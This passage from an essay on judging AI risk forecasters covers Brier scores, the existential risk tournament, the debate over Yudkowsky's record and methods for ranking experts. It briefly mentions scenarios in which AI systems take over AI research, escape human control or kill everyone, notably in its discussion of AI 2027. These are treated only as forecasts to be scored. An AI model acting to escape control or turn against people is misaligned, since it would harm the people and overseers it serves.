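Luck matters a lot in a short record. Suppose one researcher is slightly better than another, so that over an endless series of questions their Brier scores would differ by 0.02. On any single question the difference between their scores varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average difference over *n* questions then has a standard error of 0.2/√n, and the usual 95% test requires the average to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. This gives

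n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

If the researchers each publish ten forecasts a year on the same questions, they will take 38 years to cover 384 questions. Even then, the test would detect a true difference of 0.02 only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 785 questions.

These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Questions about AI usually aren't, because a year of fast progress changes many of the answers at once. By the formula for correlated experts, an average correlation of only 0.01 between the differences would make 384 questions about as informative as 80 independent ones. But if one person is much worse, with a true difference of 0.1, the same test needs only about 16 questions to show it.

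A contest between people and machines shows the same problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on the site's scale. If the two teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had clear wins in the same contest in early 2025, when the programs were much weaker. If the officer's two applicants are both competent forecasters, their records will probably look more like the 2026 result.

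### Why quiet years favour the lower number

The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year and another gives 10%. In a quiet year, the first had given a probability of 99% to what happened and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the first by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. After *n* quiet years it favours her by 1.1ⁿ to 1. To reach 10 to 1 takes

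n = ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24 years

If the second forecaster is right about the risk, there is still an 8% chance of 24 quiet years, so a correct warning can look badly wrong for decades. If the forecasters instead give 0.1% and 1% a year, it takes about 254 quiet years for the evidence to favor the lower estimate by 10 to 1.

As long as the predicted event doesn't happen, the Brier score also favours whoever gives it the lowest probability. A forecaster who says 0% every year has a perfect but misleading score until the year the event happens.

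In his 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about forecasting and AI, described people who are nearly always right even though they give the same answer every time. A security guard who hears noises at night always decides that it's the wind, and a doctor tells every patient that the symptoms are nothing to worry about. Their employers could replace them with a rock that had the answer painted on it. They may even do harm, because people feel reassured by an expert opinion that contains no information, since the guard would blame the wind even if there were burglars in the building.

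A simple score can mislead badly here. Suppose there is one burglary in 1,000 nights. The lazy guard, who never raises the alarm, makes one mistake and gets a Brier score of 0.001. A diligent guard who catches the burglar but raises ten false alarms scores 0.010, which is ten times worse. The owner would still rather employ the diligent guard, because losing the stock is much worse than taking a short walk to check a false alarm.

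This is no reason for the officer to prefer people who raise alarms. The lazy guard's rule works on 999 nights, and a guard who called the police at every noise would be useless too. But the officer shouldn't give a sceptic much credit for dismissing twenty scares that came to nothing, unless the sceptic has also sometimes been right that a danger was real.

### The tournament on existential risk

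One study has directly tested whether people who make accurate short-range forecasts tend to hold any particular view of catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They forecast 172 questions and tried to persuade each other, with cash prizes for the most persuasive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

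By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about what AI would be able to do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
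| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so it is safer to treat them as little more than one question, on which the experts did two to four times better. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

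The experts had no advantage on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The experts forecast more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may have expected technology in general to advance quickly and been lucky that AI did.

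Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change is hard to beat on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that did not beat extending the trend.

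The most important result for the officer is that participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-run risk. None of the correlations was statistically significant, so the tournament gives him no reason to think that the better forecasters are more or less worried about catastrophe.

This does not show that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated, because a noisy measure of skill can make a real link hard to detect. Suppose that 30% of the variation in participants' scores on 38 questions came from skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then appear as a correlation of about 0.16 between scores and views, which is barely large enough to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

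The scores may also differ little between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed to its finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect the same events over the next few years, those events can't show which group is right. The experts and superforecasters had also come to the tournament in different ways. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%.

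The institute also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, a skill it can measure without waiting to see whether the forecasts come true. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing whether they also make more accurate long-range forecasts. Until the results are in, the officer should treat the skill only as evidence that these people understand the other participants, who may all be wrong.

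The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

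### What the expert panel expected in 2026

The institute's standing panel has since made the same kind of mistake. At the end of 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the jump was real but smaller than it looks.

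A second example comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the panel's survey opened in April 2026, the best system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

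The superforecasters have learned more from their mistakes. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their average estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters still expect slightly less impact, but they now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. Tetlock's better forecasters likewise changed their minds when events surprised them.

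Someone can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its dangers. If the officer's sceptical applicant puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand because she thinks progress will be slow, these results should make her much less credible. They hardly affect her argument if she expects very capable AI and thinks people will control it. The officer needs to know which of an applicant's premises a track record tested before he can apply it to her estimate of catastrophe.

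### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made public claims about technology since the 1990s, so his record is unusually long. By 2022 he was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

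Two of the predictions Garfinkel cites are fairly clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected people to misuse it with fatal results. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also sponsoring a new programming language called Flare, which its developers called a huge advance.

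The next three examples depend more on Garfinkel's own views. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team having a few deep insights and producing "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then quickly improve itself. AI has since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better, though Hanson had also praised a project that turned out to be a dead end. In the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps. In 2016, Yudkowsky relied on a theorem that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising some quantity. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied that the theorem is little help in predicting how real AI systems will behave.

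Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel said in the post that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. After many people objected, he said he should have told readers that he had formed his impression while reading old documents about the history of the field and had then used the first examples that came to mind. He admitted that these could easily be a biased sample and that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how much people should defer. He also said he might drop the example about the theorem. But he stood by the comparison with nanotechnology. He argued that few people who write something foolish at 20 also found an organisation because they think a new technology is about to kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky was now making a very similar prediction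 about AI.

The concession about sampling matters most because a list of failures, like the single successful call that Denrell and Fang warned about, doesn't show how many other predictions the person made. Six failures would be a superb record out of sixty bold claims but a terrible one out of seven. Only the first two items on the list are clearly failed predictions. They suggest that Yudkowsky was capable of extreme overconfidence about this kind of question, but they are over twenty years old.

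Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. In a comment on the post, he called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made any big claims, and that anyone breaking new ground will get some things wrong. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident. But he thought the main reason to defer to anyone on such questions was to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been far ahead of other people in recognizing those ideas.

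Ngo also noticed a bias in how people compare records. Researchers who publish their all-things-considered views will look better calibrated than those who publish their independent impressions, even if they have contributed no ideas of their own.

Garfinkel replied that a thinker can be unusually innovative without assigning unusually reliable probabilities. He later used the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory as an example. The first person to take it seriously, when others dismissed it, isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have thought about their subject for longer than anyone else, but they may be attached to their theory, and some were early because they were overconfident.

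Garfinkel and Ngo were partly answering different questions, one about accurate probabilities and the other about original ideas. Ngo is surely right that a student looking for ideas should not avoid Yudkowsky because of a failed prediction about nanotechnology, but Garfinkel's distinction seems more important for someone who wants a probability. Ngo doubted that the exact figures would change many decisions, since a grant-maker who thinks a claim is 45% likely will usually do the same as one who thinks it is 90% likely. Shah replied with the example of work to prevent human extinction from engineered diseases. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, that work is worth only a ten-thousandth as much as it would be without AI. If the chance is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value.

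Ngo eventually proposed dividing resources between the policies that different thinkers would recommend, which avoids averaging their probabilities. But the officer has one grant to give, and his applicants' probabilities differ by a factor of 500, so he has good reason to care about calibration.

### Forecasts that have come due

Yudkowsky also made a forecast that someone else recorded before the outcome was known. In early 2022 he and Paul Christiano disagreed about how soon AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the chance of this happening by the 2025 contest below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* notes that OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on 19 July 2025.

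If we take Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster of this sort of question should now be 67% confident that Yudkowsky is. Had no AI won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and their Brier scores on the question, 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, are much worse than the 0.25 they would have got for saying 50%. Yudkowsky still came closer than either group in the tournament.

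Even this bet was worded ambiguously. In a discussion on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while he had meant an AI built before that summer's contest. If the first gold-level system had appeared in October, both could have claimed to have won. Christiano had also given a probability of less than 4% at first, then doubled it after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs.

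Christiano had said beforehand that an early gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. This was useful because it stopped anyone from dismissing or exaggerating the medal's significance afterwards. But his estimate concerned when powerful AI would arrive, and the bet didn't test whether such an AI would be hostile.

Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and, in one version, killing everyone. It makes many specific predictions, and the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, graded those for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the events the scenario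 places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

People who grade their own work may be lenient, though here the group gave itself a result that critics could use against it. The grading also required judgement calls. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a comment that its initial estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers was too high, because a METR study with disappointing results came out only after the scenario did. The group had expected the speedup to increase during 2025 and believes it did, but from a lower starting point, so the grade on that measure was arguably too harsh.

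The officer should give the group credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong and for publishing the result. An error of a third in the speed of AI progress is small compared with the tournament's 9.7%. But the first year of the scenario was the ordinary part, and he can infer little from its accuracy about whether the AI systems in the final chapters would turn against people.

The same thing happens with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him wrong on one claim, that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. Nobody can grade the claims that made the essays famous yet. The scorecard lists human-level AI by 2027 as open, and superintelligence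 and the rapid burst of progress leading up to it as pending.

### Sceptics by the same standard

Some sceptics' predictions have failed just as clearly. In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no system trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it. By the following year, chatbots trained on text were answering questions about this correctly. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Three years later, systems based on deep learning reached gold-medal level at the olympiad.

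Marcus can reply that his essay was mainly about reliability, and that chatbots still make things up. He also correctly predicted that 2024 would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, a price war and no GPT-5. LeCun's mistake is harder to excuse, because he said "never". But the officer should discount both failures, as he did with Garfinkel's list, because people remember these two claims for having failed, and nobody has counted all of either man's predictions.

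Robert de Neufville, a less famous sceptic who writes about forecasting, shows what a good record can look like. In 2025 he claimed that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. That was a claim about the present, and the available data suggest it was probably true, since professionals were still clearly winning the Metaculus contests. He also suspected that language models might be unsuited to forecasting because they didn't seem able to produce new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he withdrew that suspicion. He wrote that AI forecasters had come close to the best humans and that models which solve important open problems in mathematics clearly can produce insights.

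He had been working with a company that builds AI forecasters, which gave him a stake in the new view, but other evidence supports it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the differences between the best AI systems and the superforecasters were small enough to be due to chance. In September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time.

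Many sceptical claims can't be scored. If someone says that language models will never lead to human-level intelligence, he can't be proved wrong by any particular date, and he can always say that the successful system wasn't really a language model. Warnings that AI "could" escape human control can't be scored either. The officer should leave both out of the record, however often an applicant has repeated them.

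### Asking for predictions that would matter

Most existing records test the wrong things, so the officer could ask the applicants for better predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried participants, all AI experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

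The officer can't wait until 2030, but he can learn something from the answers now. Suppose the worried applicant, who says 50%, names an event that she thinks has a 30% chance of happening by 2030 and says it would raise her estimate to 80%. To be consistent, she must expect her estimate to fall to about 37% if the event doesn't happen, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 50%. If she says she would still be at 50%, he has found a mistake in her reasoning. The sceptic should face the same test. If neither can name an event before 2030 that would change their estimate, the next few years of predictions will do little to settle which of them is right.

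## What other researchers' judgement shows

Instead of scoring forecasts himself, the foundation officer could ask AI risk researchers which of their colleagues have sound views. Researchers have read each other's drafts, argued at workshops and heard which projects failed, so they know far more about his two applicants than he can learn in two weeks. But they have also learned from each other whom to admire, so their advice can be unreliable even if all of them are honest and competent.

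### Asking experts to name the experts

David Coady, who defended counting heads, is optimistic about this approach. He thinks experts on a subject work so closely together that "we can usually assume that experts will be able to recognize other experts". Some well-known rankings depend on the same idea. Lexpert ranks lawyers by how often other lawyers recommend them, and the Philosophical Gourmet Report ranks graduate programmes by asking philosophers. A client who can't judge a lawyer's legal work can still easily look up her ranking.

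Colleagues also seem well placed to judge a researcher's track record. They have seen more of her past beliefs than an outsider has, and they know how to check whether those beliefs were right, which an outsider often can't do. If they could agree on who has the best record, the officer would only have to ask them who it is.

In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang used a computer simulation to test whether a community of experts would manage this. She made the task unrealistically easy by giving every expert perfect knowledge of everyone else's record.

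### Learning about a coin

Huang's simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her beliefs. She also listens to the colleagues with the best track records, measured by their average Brier scores for predicting tosses so far. She hears what these colleagues believe but not which tosses they saw.

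Each scientist combines the two sources with a simple formula:

belief = *c* × (belief from her own evidence) + (1 − *c*) × (average belief of her chosen colleagues)

Huang draws *c* at random between 0 and 1 for each scientist. Someone with a *c* of 1 ignores her colleagues, and someone with a *c* of 0 only copies them. If a scientist with a *c* of 0.3 would give some possibility a 60% chance on her own evidence, and her colleagues give it 20%, she ends up at 32%.

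The scientists also differ in skill. When they update, they miss the answer Bayes' rule would give by a random amount each time. Each scientist's errors have a fixed standard deviation between 0 and 0.2. The scientists also vary in how choosy they are about whom they listen to, from only the top 5% of the community to the top half.

Huang gives scientists high recognition scores if good judges of colleagues listen to them, and counts people as good judges if they listen to colleagues with high scores. Because the two definitions depend on each other, a computer can start with equal scores and recalculate them until they settle. She checks how closely recognition correlates with the accuracy of each scientist's beliefs about the coin. If the correlation is strong, an outsider can safely trust the most recognised scientist.

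For comparison, she ran a version in which the scientists still rated each other by track record but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. At first, recognition was of little use to an outsider judging accuracy, but it soon became a good guide as the records grew longer.

Surprisingly, scientists who could learn from the top performers ended up with less accurate beliefs about the coin than scientists who ignored each other. The correlation between recognition and accuracy was also much weaker. These results are averages over 600 runs of 100 steps each, and longer runs gave the same result.

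### How early luck spreads

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one scientist correctly expects 60% while another expects 80%. If both predict the same five tosses, the one who is wrong will have the better score 34% of the time. Over 50 tosses, this falls to about 5%. But Huang's scientists start following the leaders at once, so a few lucky people influence everyone else before the records are long enough to separate skill from luck.

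Longer records don't solve this problem, because by then everyone holds similar beliefs. Huang points out that if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, track records will hardly separate someone who expects 70% from someone who expects 72%. By the same 95% test as for the two forecasters, telling them apart would take about 8,000 tosses, compared with about 80 for people who expect 70% and 50%.

Huang notes that finding the best scientist also matters less when everyone is about equally accurate. This makes the weaker link between recognition and accuracy less worrying than it first appears. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem, because the community would have known more about the coin if its members had stopped listening to each other.

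Huang then tried two remedies. In one, the scientists saw 50 tosses before listening to anyone. Their accuracy improved greatly once they started listening. Recognition also briefly became as good a guide as in the community that never listened, but weakened again as opinions converged. In the other, half the scientists chose their informants at random. This limited the influence of the early leaders and modestly improved both accuracy and the reliability of recognition as a guide, but these scientists sometimes learned from people who were bad at the task.

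Neither remedy is easy to use. Researchers are under pressure to take well-known results into account straight away, and data may arrive too slowly for them to wait. Random choice helps the community, but each individual would rather consult people with good records. Huang suggests that something like the effect she describes may have contributed to psychology's replication crisis, in which striking early findings about unconscious influences on behaviour became popular and later failed to replicate, though she admits that the parallel is imperfect.

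A coin is also much simpler than AI risk. Real researchers can ask a successful colleague for her reasons, and they may notice that everyone is repeating the same view. But the simulation provides 50 tosses to learn from, and nobody working on AI catastrophe has nearly that many outcomes. The officer can still apply the idea of waiting by asking each referee separately, before they have heard each other's answers, what they thought of an applicant's work when they first read it.

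### More hopeful simulations

A model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman (2022), which Huang discusses, gave better results. Its agents also estimate a proportion, using their own observations and other agents' estimates. After each round they learn the true proportion, and an agent whose estimate was accurate becomes a little more likely to consult the same sources next time. The most reliable agents end up observing the world, and the unreliable ones learn to consult them.

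Huang gives three reasons for the difference. Bruner and Holman's agents learn slowly, so they try many sources before settling on any, and no one can dominate after a lucky start. They also learn only about the agents they consulted, whereas in her model the whole community sees a lucky streak at once. And they can change how many colleagues they listen to, so the best agents can stop listening to anyone. She thinks real science is probably somewhere between the two models.

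Bruner and Holman built on work by Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni (2017) on how networks of informants can develop out of individual interactions. Douven and Kriegeskorte have since adapted the same work in *The emergent basis of expert trust*, using a large set of real people's probability judgements. Their agents gave more weight to peers who had outperformed them, and increasingly deferred to the most accurate ones. Pooling everyone's experience of each other made the community more accurate still. This looks like the opposite of Huang's result, but copying may do less harm when the inputs are judgements that people have already made.

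Shared reputations can therefore help or hurt, depending on how soon people act on them and whether they keep forming their own opinions. But the agents in these models all get regular feedback. In Huang's model and the version of Bruner and Holman's closest to it, the agents' errors are also random, and random errors tend to cancel out when people compare notes. But if every scientist had the same bias towards heads, comparing notes would only make them more confident in it.

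### Computing a ranking from endorsements

The officer could collect endorsements from the whole field and rank the researchers by computer. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed the best-known method, PageRank, in the 1990s to rank web pages for Google. It treats a link as an endorsement, which counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score. A page divides its influence among the pages it links to, so a link counts for more if it comes from a page that links to few others.

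A researcher's score is the long-run share of time that a hypothetical person spends with her as he moves from researcher to researcher. At each step, he follows one of the current researcher's endorsements with a probability of 85%, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a researcher at random.

Suppose there are only three researchers. A and B endorse each other, C endorses A, and nobody endorses C. Each of them gets 0.15/3, or 0.05, from the random jumps. Nobody endorses C, so that is her whole score. The other two scores depend on each other:

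A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + C)

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A

Putting in 0.05 for C and solving gives A a score of 0.49 and B a score of 0.46.

The calculation uses only who endorses whom, so the scores would be the same whoever is right. A and B may be brilliant researchers who recognise each other's quality, or they may share a mistake that C has noticed. B's high score also depends entirely on A's opinion. If A endorsed C instead of B, C would score 0.46 and B would fall to 0.05, even if none of the three had learned anything new about AI.

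Stanford researchers Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published a related method, EigenTrust, in 2003. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users distribute fake files and vouch for each other. EigenTrust scores each user on other users' experience of downloading from him. To stop groups of cheats from inflating their own scores, it sends the random jumps only to a few users whom the network's designers already trust.

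This makes the choice of starting points very important. Suppose A and B endorse only each other, and so do two researchers from a rival school, C and D. An officer who sends all his jumps to A will give A a score of 0.54 and B a score of 0.46, leaving nothing for C and D. A colleague who sends them all to C will give C 0.54 and D 0.46, leaving nothing for A and B. On a cognitive island, where it takes expertise to recognise expertise, the calculation can't show which of them started in the right place. EigenTrust works well for file sharing because users can open a file and see whether it is genuine. Researchers who endorse someone's views on AI catastrophe have no such check.

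### Karma and reading lists

LessWrong ranks posts and comments partly by votes. Members earn karma when others upvote what they write, and votes from members with a lot of karma count for more. Like PageRank, this system is circular, because people whose writing the community liked have more influence over how later posts and comments are ranked.

Giving established members' votes more weight is sensible because someone whose posts have impressed other members for years is probably a better judge than someone who has just joined, and because it makes it harder to swing a result with new accounts. But a small established group can then outvote everyone else. If 60 long-standing members have votes worth six points each and 300 others have votes worth one, the 60 control 360 of the 660 points. If the established members share an error, it has a good chance of determining what newcomers read.

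The forum lets readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it. Someone can give a comment karma for being well argued and also mark it as wrong, so the votes can show an outsider which comments the community respects but rejects. This depends on voters keeping the two judgements apart, though, and people usually find an argument more impressive when they like its conclusion.

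Dahlgren's advice to ask sensible people what to read is much like running PageRank by hand, starting from those people. At an effective altruism conference, Dahlgren found new things to read by asking people which blog posts had influenced them most. But if ten people in the same circle name the same influence, the officer has probably learned more about that circle than about the quality of the work.

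He can learn more from the method by starting with people in different traditions and asking each to name someone they disagree with but respect. Suppose allies praise 80% of researchers with sound views and 60% of the rest, while opponents praise 20% and 5%. These figures are invented, but the pattern seems plausible. An ally's praise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and raises a 10% chance of sound views to 13%, while an opponent's praise has a ratio of 4 and raises it to 31%.

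Opponents have biases too, and may praise whoever concedes the most to them. So the officer should look for researchers who have conceded little but whom their opponents still respect.

### Answers that are surprisingly popular

Another approach is to ask people what they believe and what they expect others to believe. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) showed that the second answer can reveal when a minority knows something the majority doesn't.

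Suppose someone who knows nothing about American geography asks a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they remember it as a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who say no probably know this. Giving more weight to confident people doesn't help, because the two sides were about equally confident when researchers tried the question. But people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority.

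The rule is to choose whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. If people know these percentages but not which case is real, they will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes. That is fewer than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular, so the rule picks "no".

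Prelec and colleagues also constructed an example to show why votes and confidence aren't enough. It compares the Philadelphia question with whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The imaginary respondents all reason perfectly by Bayes' rule.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
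| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right. The predictions differ because the respondents know different things about the two cities. They expected a large majority for Philadelphia, which it didn't get, while Columbia got more votes than they expected.

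The rule also worked fairly well with real people. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, the price of modern art, and, for dermatologists, whether a skin lesion was malignant. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The art questions are the closest to AI risk. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to give any unfamiliar work a high price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted that fact once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price once about a quarter of the professionals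 voted for it. AI researchers all know that most predictions of disaster fail, so a vote on whether AI is dangerous could overcount that fact in the same way.

The officer could use the rule to correct for fame. Suppose he asks ten specialists which of two applicants has sounder views, and what share of the other specialists will agree with them. Six choose the more famous applicant, but on average the specialists predicted that eight would. The less famous applicant is therefore surprisingly popular, perhaps because the four who chose her had read her work. With only ten specialists, though, this could easily be luck. If each independently had an 80% chance of choosing the more famous applicant, six or fewer would do so about 12% of the time.

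### What the rule needs

The proof assumes a very large number of respondents who share the same background knowledge and differ only in their private evidence. It also assumes they know how people would vote in each possible world. Prelec and colleagues show that the rule can still work when some of these assumptions fail, for example when people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely, or guess 50% because the question is too hard.

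The rule is guaranteed to find the best answer given the evidence available to the respondents, but the researchers say that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. If every atlas in America gave Philadelphia as Pennsylvania's capital, nobody would know that it was Harrisburg, and the rule would have no informed minority to find. Similarly, if everyone who studies AI risk relies on the same flawed argument, the rule will return the answer that the argument supports.

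The rule can also go wrong when people are bad at predicting each other. Suppose 3% of a crowd believe that the moon landings were faked. The other 97% guess that 1% believe this, while the believers guess 5%. The average prediction is about 1.1%, so "faked" is nearly three times as popular as predicted and wins. Real people, unlike perfect reasoners, are often surprised by how many others believe in conspiracies. On AI risk, engineers who never read LessWrong may underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried. The rule would then favour the worried side, even if the worried engineers knew nothing that the others didn't.

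People could also cheat by predicting too few votes for the answer they want to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme Prelec had invented earlier. It pays people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that prove more common than people predicted.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. Lehmann found the evidence for these schemes too weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because respondents seldom understand them. Most experiments on the truth serum didn't explain it to participants, and only told them that honest answers would earn them the most. That message alone had a large effect. In one study, people who really had to give the money donated 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked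 what they would give said 77%, but those who were also told that honesty paid best said 47%.

### Paying people to predict each other

The payment problem is worse for catastrophes, because forecasters can't collect a reward if the world has ended. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of catastrophe is *p* and states *q*, and her employer charges her the Brier penalty only if the world survives. Her expected penalty is

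(1 − *p*) × *q*²

which is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever she believes. Lehmann gives the similar example of an employee who has to estimate the chance that the firm will go bankrupt before it pays her.

Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying forecasters to predict other people's forecasts, which anyone can check immediately. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two separate teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to look hard for the truth, their best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

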